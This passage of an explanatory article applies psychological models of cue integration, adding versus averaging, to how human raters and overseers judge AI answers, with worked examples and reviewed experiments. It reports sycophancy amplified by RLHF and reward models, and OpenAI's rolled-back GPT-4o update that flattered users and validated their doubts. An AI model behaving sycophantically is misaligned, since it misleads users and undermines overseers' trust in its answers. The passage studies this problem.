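# How people combine conflicting signals when they judge AI answers

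## What an overseer sees and why the signals conflict

When people judge how good something is, they usually have to combine several pieces of information into one verdict, which psychologists call cue integration. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have built and tested mathematical models of this process, for judgments as different as how much blame a child deserves and how heavy a block is. People who check AI answers face the same task. A chatbot's answer can come with a stated confidence level, links to sources and the result of an automated check, and the reader usually knows something about the subject too. These signals often conflict, and how people resolve the conflict affects whether they catch errors. It also affects what later AI systems learn to produce, because companies train those systems on human ratings.

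Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year the Suez Canal opened. The chatbot answers 1869, displays a confidence of 95% and cites two web pages. It adds a sentence about how much the canal shortened the voyage from London to Bombay. An automated checker compares each sentence with the cited pages and marks the one about the voyage as unsupported. The rater has a vague memory that the canal opened in 1859.

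The answer is right. Digging began in 1859, which may be where the memory comes from. But a rater who does not look it up cannot know this, and must judge the answer from four conflicting signals.

### Who oversees, and what they produce

An overseer is anyone who judges AI output. Some are raters whom AI companies pay to score or compare answers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation as one of the ways Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acquires data.

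Others are professionals who used to do a job themselves and now check a machine's work. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses that affect safety, health or fundamental rights. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes and a sample solution to check the points an AI grader had awarded to 82 student answers. That left less than 15 seconds for each answer. Many tried to check every test individually and found this ineffective and frustrating.

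Ordinary users are overseers too. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, and only 14 said they always did.

After checking, an overseer gives a score, chooses between two answers, or decides whether to accept one. In a separate experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people each rated a single chatbot answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that an AI "Worker" had selected the right piece. They separately rated how confident the Worker sounded, since a person can notice that the Worker sounds confident without believing it. They also chose whether to accept the selection, undo it, ask for an explanation or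 a check, or give a more specific instruction.

The form of the verdict limits what a researcher can learn from it. If the checker's flag lowers the rater's belief in the Suez answer from 90 to 70, a 0–100 score records the drop, but an accept-or-reject button does not, because the rater accepts either way. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) criticizes earlier work on AI answers for typically looking at accept-or-reject outcomes and missing more gradual changes in belief.

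A plain choice can also hide conflict between signals unless the rater reports a confidence. On one item in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), three raters working alone all correctly answered "no", with confidences of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three others who saw AI-written help all answered "yes", with confidences of 50%, 25% and 50%. This item was selected because the help misled everyone who saw it, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Still, the low confidence suggests a conflict that the three identical wrong answers alone would have hidden.

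### From ratings to a reward model

Companies use such verdicts to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict human ratings. In the common version, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a numerical reward, r, and training adjusts these rewards until they reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the formula that most developers use, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The developer then trains the AI to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the AI's starting behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,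 or RLHF. It doesn't record why a rater preferred A. If raters lean towards answers with citations, good or bad, the reward model learns to score citations highly and the AI learns to supply them.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such leanings in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model based on formatting alone would score the formatted answer about 0.64 higher. The formatted answers may have been better in other ways, so the researchers also rewrote answers to make pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. On these pairs, the features had a slightly negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12 on average) and a clearly positive one with the preferences of reward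 models (+0.36). A reward model can apparently learn a preference from raters' choices and apply it more strongly than the raters would. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) similarly describes how RLHF turns a slight length bias in the rating data into a strong one.

Shapira and colleagues examined the same process for sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses and kept only the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and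 fell on the others.

Their mathematics also shows that counting raters' preferences is not enough to predict this tilt, because strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose an agreeing answer competes with ten different corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but to the tenth, which is especially clear, only 1% of the time. The corrections still end up with a higher average reward than the agreeing answer.

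*BA-DPO* (2026) points out that standard RLHF treats all raters as if they shared one underlying reward. It therefore combines the judgments of a rater who distrusts citations and a rater who loves them into a single score, and most of the difference between them is lost.

### Cues, values and weights

A cue is one piece of information that bears on the quality of an answer. The rater of the Suez answer has four cues. Each has a scale value, the point on the judgment scale where the rater would place the answer based on that cue alone. The values below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right).

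| Cue | What the rater has | Scale value |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | "95%" beside the answer | 90 |
| Citations | Links to two web pages | 80 |
| Automated check | One sentence marked as unsupported | 40 |
| Own knowledge | A hazy memory of 1859 | 20 |

A cue's weight is how much it counts in the final judgment, and it is separate from the cue's scale value. The memory of 1859 strongly suggests that the answer is wrong, but a rater who knows the memory is hazy may give it almost no weight. For emotional cues from sight and sound, *Understanding audiovisual affective processing* similarly distinguishes between how pleasant a cue seems and how strongly it contributes to the overall impression. Two raters could agree on every number in the table and still score the answer 80 and 35 because they weigh the cues differently.

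How much weight a rater gives a cue often depends on credibility, meaning how far the rater believes the cue's source. Credibility has two parts, perceived expertise and perceived freedom from bias. A rater may think a chatbot knows a lot and still suspect that its maker tuned it to sound sure. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that readers at first discounted material from sources they thought untrustworthy.

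A cue's credibility is how much the rater believes it, while its validity is how well it predicts whether the answer is good, regardless of what anyone believes. *Data in context* (2021), which deals with factory work, gives the example of how strongly temperature and machine speed predict broken chocolate. For the chatbot, one could collect a thousand answers marked "95%" and count how many are right. If only 700 were, a rater who took the percentage at face value would be trusting the cue too much.

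The last term is the integration rule: the formula, such as adding or averaging, by which scale values and weights become one judgment.

### Conflicts of direction and of strength

The stated confidence puts the answer well above the middle of the scale, while the half-memory of 1859 puts it well below. Most people would recognise this as a conflict and might stop to look up the date.

Cues can also agree in direction but differ in strength. Suppose one of the two cited pages is an old forum post that mentions 1869 in passing. A rater who saw only that post would put the answer at 60. The post supports the answer, but much more weakly than the 95% does. A rater may not notice any conflict, but the difference affects the final score. Weak support raises the judgment if the rater adds cues together, but can lower it if the rater averages them.

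Before OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it had signals that pointed in opposite directions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most of the company's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the update. The new version flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began a full rollback within four days. Its training had used a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company thinks helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

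OpenAI has since promised to give hands-on testing more weight. That seems sensible, but one bad launch does not show that testers' hunches are usually more accurate than user tests, especially since companies rarely write long post-mortems about hunches that turned out to be wrong.

### Anderson's three steps, and a rival

The American psychologist Norman Anderson developed information integration theory to describe how people turn several cues into one response. His *Information Integration Theory* (2016) divides the process into three steps, called valuation, integration and action.

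Valuation turns each cue into a value on the judgment scale, and that value depends on the person. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence percentages. Some took the percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already done the checking. "95%" will therefore not have the same scale value for all of them. The value also depends on the person's goal. The checker's flag can be nearly irrelevant to a rater who has to judge only the year, but not to one who has to judge the whole answer.

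A complicated cue may still enter the judgment as a single number. Anderson describes an experiment in which wives and husbands judged how bad a child's harmful act was, talked it over, and judged again. The whole conversation acted as one unit in each spouse's revised judgment. A cited web page could plausibly work the same way.

Integration combines the values into one internal judgment. In another of Anderson's examples, people rated how naughty a child was for throwing a rock that hurt another child. The experimenters varied the thrower's intent and the amount of harm, and the ratings fitted a simple rule that adds harm and responsibility. *Modeling Emotional Valence Integration From Voice and Touch* applies the scheme to emotion. In its model, a person values a touch and a voice separately on a scale from −100 to 100, then combines the two values.

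Action turns the internal judgment into an observable response, such as a mark on a scale or a click. Two raters may privately score the Suez answer at 65, but one accepts it while the other, who has a stricter threshold, rejects it. To keep this step from distorting the results, Anderson has participants practise with the scale first and shows them extreme examples that fix its two ends.

Anderson thinks people's reports of which cues they used can't be trusted, and the size–weight illusion helps explain why. A 250-gram block feels heavier when it is small than when it is large, but the people lifting it are hardly aware that size affects their judgment. Similarly, an overseer who says they judged an answer by its sources may have been partly influenced by its neat formatting. This is an extrapolation, since Anderson's evidence comes from lifted blocks, blame and descriptions of people,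 not AI answers.

A rival idea is that people pick one cue and ignore the rest instead of combining them. Chaiken (1980) recalls an earlier psychologist's picture of the "lazy organism", who accepts or rejects a message because of its source without taking in the arguments. *Data in context* describes a similar shortcut, in which people choose the option that does best on the most important cue. A rater in a hurry might see two links under the Suez answer and click "accept" without noticing the checker's flag.

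*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reviews research in which linear models, which weight each cue and add up the results, fit human judgments quite well. More complicated patterns usually explained little of the variation. The same research found that people differ a good deal in how they weight cues, even with long experience of a task, and that they become less consistent as the number of cues grows.

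A weighted average can fit a rater's scores well even if the rater uses only one cue, because an average that puts nearly all its weight on one cue gives almost the same scores as a rule that ignores the others. Group averages can also mislead. If half the raters go only by the citations and half only by the stated confidence, the average score will respond to both cues, although no single rater has combined them. To find out what an individual does, a researcher needs many judgments from the same person, with each cue varied separately.

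## Adding and averaging, and how to tell them apart

Weak support, such as the old forum post that mentions 1869, raises a rater's score if the rater adds, but can lower it if the rater averages. Starting in the 1960s, psychologists ran many experiments to find out whether people add or average, mostly by asking participants to rate imaginary people described by a few adjectives. Almost none of this work used AI answers, so applying it to overseers is an extrapolation.

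### Three formulas

Each rule starts from an initial impression, the judgment a person would give before seeing any cue. For a chatbot's answer it might reflect how often the chatbot has been right before. Birnbaum (1976), in *Intuitive Numerical Prediction*, compared three rules that start this way. For two cues, and with each cue's pull measured from the initial impression, they are:

**Additive:** J = s₀ + w₁(s₁ − s₀) + w₂(s₂ − s₀)

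**Constant-weight averaging:** J = s₀ + [b·w₁(s₁ − s₀) + c·w₂(s₂ − s₀)] / (a + b + c)

**Relative-weight averaging:** J = s₀ + [w₁(s₁ − s₀) + w₂(s₂ − s₀)] / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

J is the final judgment and s₀ is the initial impression. The scale values of the two cues are s₁ and s₂, so (s₁ − s₀) is the difference between what the first cue indicates and what the person thought beforehand. It is positive for a cue that favours the answer and negative for one that counts against it. The weights w₁ and w₂ are larger for cues the person considers better. If a cue is missing, its term drops out of the numerator and its weight out of the denominator.

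Under the additive rule, each cue moves the judgment by a fixed amount, whatever else the person sees. Relative-weight averaging instead takes a weighted average of the initial impression and the cues, (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂), where w₀ is the weight of the initial impression. Each new cue adds to the total weight and so reduces the influence of the others, and a good cue reduces it more than a poor one.

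Constant-weight averaging lies between these. The numbers a, b and c are fixed shares for the initial impression, the first cue and the second cue, and they don't depend on how good the cues are. The person first discounts each cue for its quality by moving it towards the initial impression, then averages the discounted values using those shares. A second cue therefore reduces the influence of the first by the same amount whether the second cue is excellent or nearly worthless.

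### One strong cue and one mild cue

Suppose a rater starts with an initial impression of 50, with a weight of 1. A strong cue has a scale value of 90 and a weight of 2. With relative-weight averaging, the rater's judgment is

(1 × 50 + 2 × 90) / 3 = 76.7.

The rater doesn't go all the way to 90, the cue's own value, because the initial impression still counts.

Now the rater sees a mild cue with a scale value of 65 and a weight of 1. It favours the answer, but the judgment falls:

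(1 × 50 + 2 × 90 + 1 × 65) / 4 = 73.75.

Psychologists call this loss of confidence dilution. When a new cue arrives, an average moves towards the cue's value, closing a fraction of the gap equal to the cue's share of the total weight. Here the mild cue has a quarter of the weight and lies 11.7 points below the current judgment, so the judgment drops by 2.9 points. For a rater who had seen nothing else, the same cue would raise the judgment from 50 to 57.5. Under averaging, weak support therefore lowers a rater's confidence in an answer they already believe, although it raises their confidence in one they doubt.

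The additive rule matches the averaging rule on single cues if the strong cue has a weight of 2/3, which gives a judgment of 76.7, and the mild cue has a weight of 1/2, which gives 57.5. When both cues are present, the additive rule gives 84.2, so the mild cue raises the judgment by 7.5 points instead of lowering it by 2.9, as it does under averaging.

People usually become more certain when they see more evidence of the same kind, which might seem to favour adding. But averaging predicts this too. Two strong cues give

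(1 × 50 + 2 × 90 + 2 × 90) / 5 = 82,

compared with 76.7 for one, because the second cue reduces the relative weight of the initial impression from a third to a fifth. A third strong cue gives 84.3. The judgment creeps towards 90 and never passes it. If the initial impression had no weight, one strong cue would already give 90 and a second would change nothing. With the additive weights above, two strong cues give 103.3, which is off the scale.

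### Crossing one cue with another

In a factorial design, people see every level of one cue paired with every level of another. For AI answers, a researcher could pair three levels of stated confidence with a pass or fail on an automated check, and have people rate all six combinations. Each confidence level appears equally often with a pass and with a fail, so the researcher can separate the effects of the two cues.

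In the example below, the three confidence levels have scale values of 50, 70 and 90, a failed check has a value of 30, and a passed check has a value of 70. The initial impression is 50. The averaging weights are 2 for confidence, 1 for the check and 1 for the initial impression. The adding weights are 0.5 for confidence and 0.25 for the check.

| What the rater sees | Low confidence (50) | Medium confidence (70) | High confidence (90) |
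|---|---|---|---|
| Failed check, either rule | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Passed check, either rule | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| No check, adding | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| No check, averaging | 50 | 63.3 | 76.7 |

Adding and averaging give the same numbers for all six combinations. On a graph with confidence on the horizontal axis and one line for each result of the check, both rules produce two parallel lines 10 points apart. No amount of data from these six combinations could show which rule the raters used.

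The cases without a check do separate the rules. Under adding, their line is parallel to the other two, because confidence has the same effect with or without a check. Under averaging, their line is steeper, because confidence no longer shares the weight with a check and so moves the judgment by 26.7 points instead of 20. It also crosses the line for a passed check. A pass raises the judgment from 50 to 55 at low confidence but lowers it from 76.7 to 75 at high confidence.

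To tell constant-weight from relative-weight averaging, the researcher has to change the quality of one cue and measure whether the effect of the other changes. Suppose raters learn that the checker is far more accurate than they thought, and its weight rises from 1 to 4. The effect of confidence then falls from 20 points to 11.4 under relative-weight averaging but stays at 20 under constant-weight averaging.

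The use of parallel lines as a test goes back to Norman Anderson, whose *Context Effects as Foundation for Unified Theory* states the reasoning as a theorem with two premises. The first is that the internal judgment is the sum of the values of the two cues. The second is that the rating is a linear function of that judgment, so equal steps in belief produce equal steps on the scale. If both are true, the lines must be parallel, and the column averages show how far apart the levels of the column cue are in the rater's mind. In the table, the column averages for the six combinations are 50, 60 and 70, which are evenly spaced, like the scale values of 50, 70 and 90 that produced them.

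Parallel lines strongly support the premises but don't prove them. In principle, raters could combine cues non-additively and also use the scale unevenly, and the two effects could cancel exactly. Anderson no longer considers this a serious worry. Averaging gives parallel lines only if a cue has the same weight at all its levels. If a failed check counts for more than a passed one, the lines won't be parallel even though the rater is averaging.

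### More adjectives, and milder ones

Anderson published the classic test of adding against averaging in 1965. People rated how much they would like someone described by either two or four adjectives. Some descriptions had two very favourable adjectives, and others had two very favourable and two mildly favourable ones. If people added the values of the adjectives, they would like the person with the longer description more, but they liked that person slightly less. Similarly, they disliked someone described by two very unfavourable adjectives slightly less when the description also included two mildly unfavourable ones.

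Four very favourable adjectives produced higher ratings than two. Averaging the adjectives alone cannot explain this, because four equally good traits have the same mean as two. If the average also includes an initial impression, it explains both results, as in the example with cues of 90 and 65.

Later results were less clear. In Singh's *Set-size effect in impression formation as a function of set homogeneity-heterogeneity*, thirty people rated 16 hypothetical persons, each described by four or eight traits. The averaging model predicted that the number of traits would have a similar effect in uniform and mixed sets, but the effect appeared only in uniform sets. The cues beside an AI answer are usually mixed, so this exception may matter more for people overseeing AI than it did for people judging others from trait adjectives.

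The way experimenters ask can also affect the answers they get. In another experiment, people read a strongly favourable or unfavourable piece of information about someone, then a milder piece of the same kind. They were asked whether the milder piece made them like the person more, less or the same, and 65% of their answers matched what adding predicts. They may have reported whether the new information was favourable or unfavourable instead of comparing their impressions before and after reading it. To find out whether a citation raises confidence in an answer, a company would do better to compare ratings with and without the citation than to ask users whether it helped.

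Despite such exceptions, *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, a report on how people draw inferences from samples, ranks averaging as one of the two best-supported findings about human judgment. In its words, judgments "often appear to follow an averaging rule". People can do this without calculating an average. If they move their judgment part of the way towards each new cue, the result will be close to an average. If they move it by the same fraction of the distance every time, the latest cue counts the most, and the report does describe a strong recency effect, in which later information had more influence.

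### Learning how good each cue is

A researcher can't know how much each adjective ought to count, so Birnbaum built a task in which people learned the validity of the cues for themselves. Fifty-three undergraduates predicted a number printed on the back of a card. The numbers averaged 20. The front of the card showed a "hint" of 70, 85, 100, 115 or 130. In some decks the hint had low validity, with a correlation of 0.447 with the number on the back. In others the correlation was 0.894.

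The students wrote down a prediction for each card, then turned it over to see the right answer. After several rounds with each kind of hint, they made predictions without feedback, sometimes from one hint and sometimes from two. When there were two, the first always had low validity and the second had either low or high validity. The students were told that the hints were independent, meaning that neither could be used to predict the other.

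The students had learned which hints to trust, and the high-validity hint moved their predictions more. The low-validity hint had the most influence when it appeared alone, less beside another low-validity hint, and the least beside a high-validity one. The drop in influence from one hint to two contradicts adding. The further drop when the second hint had higher validity contradicts constant-weight averaging, in which the validity of one hint does not affect the influence of another.

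Birnbaum then found the weights that best fitted the predictions. With the initial impression set at 1, a low-validity hint had a weight of 1.64 and a high-validity hint 5.21. These give the low-validity hint the following relative weights:

| What the student saw | Calculation | Relative weight of the low-validity hint |
|---|---|---|
| That hint alone | 1.64 / (1 + 1.64) | 62% |
| With another low-validity hint | 1.64 / (1 + 1.64 + 1.64) | 38% |
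| With a high-validity hint | 1.64 / (1 + 1.64 + 5.21) | 21% |

For 47 of the 53 students, including 18 of the 20 taking a statistics course, the low-validity hint had less influence on predictions when it appeared beside the better hint. The pattern therefore did not come from pooling different people.

Adding was the right approach here because the hints were independent. After a high-validity hint of 130, the prediction should be 24, and a low-validity hint of 115 should then raise it to 25. With Birnbaum's fitted values, a student would instead start at about 24.5 and drop to 24.1 after the second hint. Whether averaging is a mistake outside the laboratory depends on how much the cues overlap, because overlap affects how they should be weighted.

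One possible explanation is that the students didn't believe the hints were independent. If two hints mostly repeat each other, the second should have less influence, so someone who thought they overlapped would behave much as the students did. Birnbaum doubts this explanation because six graduate students also did the task, and three of them were specialists in quantitative psychology who should have understood independence. One of the six, a social psychologist, worked out the optimal predictions. The other five answered intuitively, and their results were almost identical to the undergraduates'. Some said afterwards that their predictions had "felt right".

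The experiment also shows why a good statistical fit is weak evidence that people follow a particular rule. A simple additive equation correlated at 0.98 with the students' average predictions, although their behaviour contradicted adding. Relative-weight averaging reached 0.995. Many studies in which linear models fit human judgments "quite well" could contain the same kind of contradiction unnoticed, unless the researchers varied the number or quality of the cues.

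A narrower design would have misled researchers in other ways. The students' weights were close to optimal for pairs of low-validity hints, so a researcher who tested only those pairs might have concluded that people are excellent intuitive statisticians. When a low-validity hint was paired with a high-validity one, both weights were too small, and a researcher who tested only these pairs might have concluded that people are too cautious. With a single hint, the students overreacted. Relative-weight averaging explains all three results with one set of weights.

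### When the lines are not parallel

Researchers often find lines that are not parallel, which can mean two different things. In the first experiment in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* (Birnbaum, 1974), 300 students rated from 1 to 9 how much they would like people described by two adjectives. Each description paired one of five adjectives, ranging from very unlikeable to very likeable, with one of five others. The lines fanned out because changing one adjective affected the rating much more when the other was pleasant than when it was nasty. Almost nine in ten students showed this pattern.

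A nasty trait may blunt the effect of whatever else one learns about a person. Or the students may have added up the traits but used the rating scale unevenly, so that the same difference in liking produced a smaller difference in ratings at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Stretching the bottom of the scale removed most of the fanning, but that doesn't show that the stretching was justified, because it was chosen to make the ratings fit the assumption that people add.

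Birnbaum settled the matter in the last of four experiments by asking for a different kind of judgment. People saw two hypothetical persons at a time, each described by two adjectives, and rated how much more they would like one than the other. If people add, replacing "sly" with "understanding" should make the same difference whatever the other adjective is. The ratings contradicted this, and no stretching of the scale could make them fit, so the nasty traits really had reduced the effect of the others.

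An averaging model can produce this fanning if weights vary with scale value. In Birnbaum's first experiment, the best-fitting weight was 1.92 for the least likeable adjectives and 0.90 for the most likeable. When a very negative adjective is paired with a positive one, it has most of the total weight, so the positive one changes the average little. If the same were true of AI answers, a confident tone or a list of sources would make little difference once a check had failed, but we can't assume that from ratings of adjectives.

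Some exceptions came from the meaning of particular words. "Self-confident" was usually more likeable than "shy", but students liked a self-confident, malicious person less than a shy, malicious one. A self-confident person may seem more likely to act on malice. No single value and weight for "self-confident" can produce this reversal.

Uneven use of the scale is less of a problem when lines cross. A rater may compress the top of a 0–100 scale, giving two different judgments nearly the same rating, but compression can't reverse their order. In the confidence example, averaging makes a passed check raise the judgment at low confidence and lower it at high confidence. If real ratings showed this pattern, no stretching of the scale could make them consistent with adding.

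### Separating weights from scale values

Suppose a passed check raises a rater's score by only 5 points. The rater may think the pass is weak evidence, or that it is strong evidence from a checker that deserves little weight. If raters add, we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, because the additive formula contains only the product of weight and distance, w(s − s₀). A weight of 0.5 with a distance of 10 gives the same 5 points as a weight of 0.25 with a distance of 20.

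Under relative-weight averaging, a cue's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so a higher weight for one cue reduces the influence of every other cue. A pass on the automated check will therefore greatly reduce the influence of stated confidence if the pass has a high weight, even when it is weak evidence, but will barely reduce it if the pass has a low weight, even when it is strong evidence. To use this effect, a researcher needs ratings of answers with different numbers of cues. *Averaging models* (Vidotto, Massidda and Noventa, 2010) describes the standard method, which adds designs with fewer cues to the full design. An experiment with stated confidence, citations and an automated check would include every combination of all three, every combination of each pair, and each cue on its own. Even then, only the ratios between weights are meaningful, which is why Birnbaum could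 set the weight of the initial impression at 1.

Estimates of weights are also much less reliable than estimates of scale values. Vidotto and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated data with known true values. Two cues had three levels each, every level had its own weight, and the responses ran from 0 to 20. With only five repetitions and fairly noisy responses, a scale value of 16 was estimated at 16.1 on average, but a weight that should have been four times the smallest one was estimated at 9.3 times. With 15 repetitions and a third of the noise, the estimate for the same weight was 4.2 times.

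The order of the weights was easier to recover. In the noisiest condition, the procedure correctly ranked any two neighbouring weights in roughly 80–95% of the simulations. So a modest experiment might reliably show that a rater gives more weight to an automated check than to citations, but showing that the rater gives it three times as much weight would require far more data.

### Misspellings and shouting

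A more recent experiment used online text that resembles what overseers read. Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, asked 301 people in the UK to rate short passages about multiple sclerosis, written as replies on an unmoderated health forum. Each of the nine passages had four versions: one clean, one with five misspellings, one with five words or phrases in all capitals, and one with both. Each person saw every passage once, in a randomly chosen version, and rated its trustworthiness on a slider scored from 0 to 100. Nobody told the participants that the study was about spelling or capitals.

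Misspellings lowered trust by 8.86 points, capitals by 6.41, and the two together by 14.33. If the two effects had added exactly, the drop would have been 15.27. The difference of 0.94 is well within the margin of error (95% confidence interval −2.34 to 4.24). The most and least trusted passages were about 27 points apart, so a handful of surface errors lowered trust by roughly half as much as the largest difference in content.

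Witchel and colleagues conclude that the penalties add up and that readers don't stop at the first bad sign. The averages fit that description, but they don't show that any individual reader added the penalties, because group averages can hide readers who react to only one kind of error.

The result doesn't count against averaging either, because this design can't separate adding from averaging. Every passage has some standard of spelling and capitalization, and even clean spelling is a cue, though an unremarkable one. All four versions therefore contain the same number of cues at different levels, like the six combinations of confidence and check. Suppose spelling and capitals each have a relative weight of 20%. If misspellings lower the scale value for spelling from 60 to 16, the overall judgment drops by 8.8 points. If shouting lowers the value for capitals from 60 to 28, the judgment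 drops by 6.4. Together they lower it by 15.2, the sum of the separate drops, even though the person is only averaging.

Readers might not notice correct spelling, so that an error is a new cue that enters the average only when it appears. Averaging would then predict a combined penalty smaller than the sum of the separate penalties, because each error would reduce the other's weight. But the difference could be small. If the passage and the initial impression together have four times the weight of either kind of error, separate penalties of 8.86 and 6.41 imply a combined penalty of 12.7. That is 2.5 points less than the sum, and the confidence interval includes a difference of that size. Even if readers treat errors this way, the experiment was too imprecise to rule out averaging.

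A decisive experiment would need cues that can be absent, and AI interfaces can show an answer with or without a confidence percentage, a source or a checker's verdict. Raters could judge some answers with one strong supporting cue, and others with the same cue plus a mild one, such as the forum post, to see whether the mild cue raises or lowers their scores. The experiment could also vary how accurate raters believe the checker to be, to see whether everything else on the screen influences them less when they think the checker is more accurate.

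## How the credibility of a source changes its influence

*Combining information from sources that vary in credibility* (Birnbaum, Wong and Wong, 1976) tested whether people rely less on other information when one source is more credible. The experiment used the example of used cars, which may have hidden defects, so someone judging a car's value has to rely partly on what other people report.

### A book price and a friend's estimate

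Fifty students with driving licences estimated the true value of used cars from two numbers. One was the blue book value, a standard American price based on a car's year, model and mileage but not its condition. The other was an estimate from a friend who had spent 30 minutes inspecting and driving the car.

The three friends were a competent driver who had bought cars before, someone who had taken some classes in car repair, and an expert mechanic whose hobby was working on sports cars. The instructions described all three as unbiased, so they differed only in expertise. The main design paired each friend with four book prices, from $350 to $650, and five estimates, from $300 to $700.

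If there is no initial impression, relative-weight averaging starts at the book price and moves towards the friend's estimate by a fraction equal to the friend's relative weight. The weights that best fitted the students' judgments were 0.145, 0.303 and 0.745 for the three friends and 0.255 for the book price. The table applies these weights to a car with a book price of $350 that the friend values at $700.

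| Friend's expertise | Friend's relative weight | Predicted judgment | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.145 / (0.145 + 0.255) = 0.36 | $477 | $449 |
| Medium | 0.303 / (0.303 + 0.255) = 0.54 | $540 | $525 |
| High | 0.745 / (0.745 + 0.255) = 0.745 | $611 | $592 |

For the expert, for example, the prediction is 350 + 0.745 × (700 − 350) = 611.

The predictions are $15 to $28 too high, partly because they use dollar amounts as scale values. In the subjective values that fitted the judgments, the step from $600 to $700 was smaller than the step from $300 to $400. If the $700 estimate had a scale value of 675, the predictions for the two better-qualified friends would be $526 and $592, almost exactly what the students said. The prediction for the least expert friend would still be $19 too high.

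The model also implies that a friend's expertise should make no difference when the friend's estimate equals the book price. The results were close to this. In a plot of judgments against the friend's estimate, the lines for the three friends crossed near the book price.

If people added the two estimates, a $100 increase in the book price would raise their judgment by the same amount whoever inspected the car. With the fitted weights, and again taking dollars at face value, it raises the judgment by $64 when the least expert friend inspected the car, $46 for the middle one and $26 for the mechanic. The students' judgments followed this pattern. The book counted less when the friend was more expert, even though it was equally reliable in every case, which rules out both adding and averaging with constant weights.

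### Adjectives from acquaintances

Two different prices for one car can't both be right, which may have pushed the students towards a compromise. Birnbaum and colleagues therefore used adjectives in their second experiment, since a person can be both loyal and blunt. Another 50 students rated how much they would like people described by one or two adjectives, each from an acquaintance who had known the person for one meeting, three months or three years.

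A favourable adjective raised the rating more, and an unfavourable one lowered it more, when it came from an acquaintance who had known the person longer. Each adjective had less effect in a pair than alone, which contradicts the idea that people simply add the effects together. It also had less effect when the other acquaintance had known the person longer, which contradicts constant-weight averaging. People therefore compromised between sources that didn't strictly contradict each other, as well as between sources that disagreed about a price. The cues in an AI answer often don't strictly contradict each other either. For example, an answer can have a confident tone, good citations and one unsupported sentence.

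When both acquaintances had known the person longer, both adjectives had more influence, because the initial impression lost relative weight.

*Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* (2016) describes a similar result for judging how likely a claim is to be true, which is closer to an overseer's task. In a web experiment, 153 people judged how likely it was that a cab in a hit-and-run accident was blue. They saw the percentage of night-time accidents that involved blue cabs and, in most cases, testimony from a witness who could correctly identify 60% or 80% of cabs at night. The accident percentage had the most influence when there was no witness. Averaging fitted the judgments much better than a version of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, even when the researchers let people's subjective probabilities differ from the stated ones.

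### Wyer's case against averaging

The psychologist Robert Wyer defended the additive rule in 1974 with an experiment on pairs of adjectives from different sources. In 40 of 48 comparisons, making the source of the milder adjective more credible made the overall rating more extreme. This looks like strong evidence against averaging, because giving a mild adjective more weight should make the average milder.

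Birnbaum and colleagues replied that it depends on the initial impression. Suppose the initial impression is 11 with a weight of 2, the milder adjective is 15 with a weight of 1, and the stronger one is 18 with a weight of 1. The average is

(2 × 11 + 1 × 15 + 1 × 18) / 4 = 13.75.

If the source of the milder adjective becomes more credible and its weight rises to 2, the average becomes

(2 × 11 + 2 × 15 + 1 × 18) / 5 = 14.

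The rating becomes more extreme because the "mild" value of 15 is still above the current judgment of 13.75. If the initial impression had a weight of 0.5, the first average would be 15.4, and the same change would lower it to 15.3. Averaging can therefore predict a change in either direction, and Wyer's comparisons can't show whether people add or average.

Wyer also proposed a different account, in which each adjective brings to mind a range of people, some more likeable than others, and people judge a pair of adjectives by the overlap between the two ranges. Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992), in *Distributional Theories of Impression Formation*, tested this account by asking students to imagine 100 people with a given trait and say how many they would like or dislike. On average, students said they would dislike 46 of the 100 very much if the people had one very unfavourable trait,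 and 56 if they had two. Overlap doesn't explain the increase, because two equally bad traits with the same range overlap completely. Averaging explains the increase if the average includes the initial impression.

### When the lowest value counts for more

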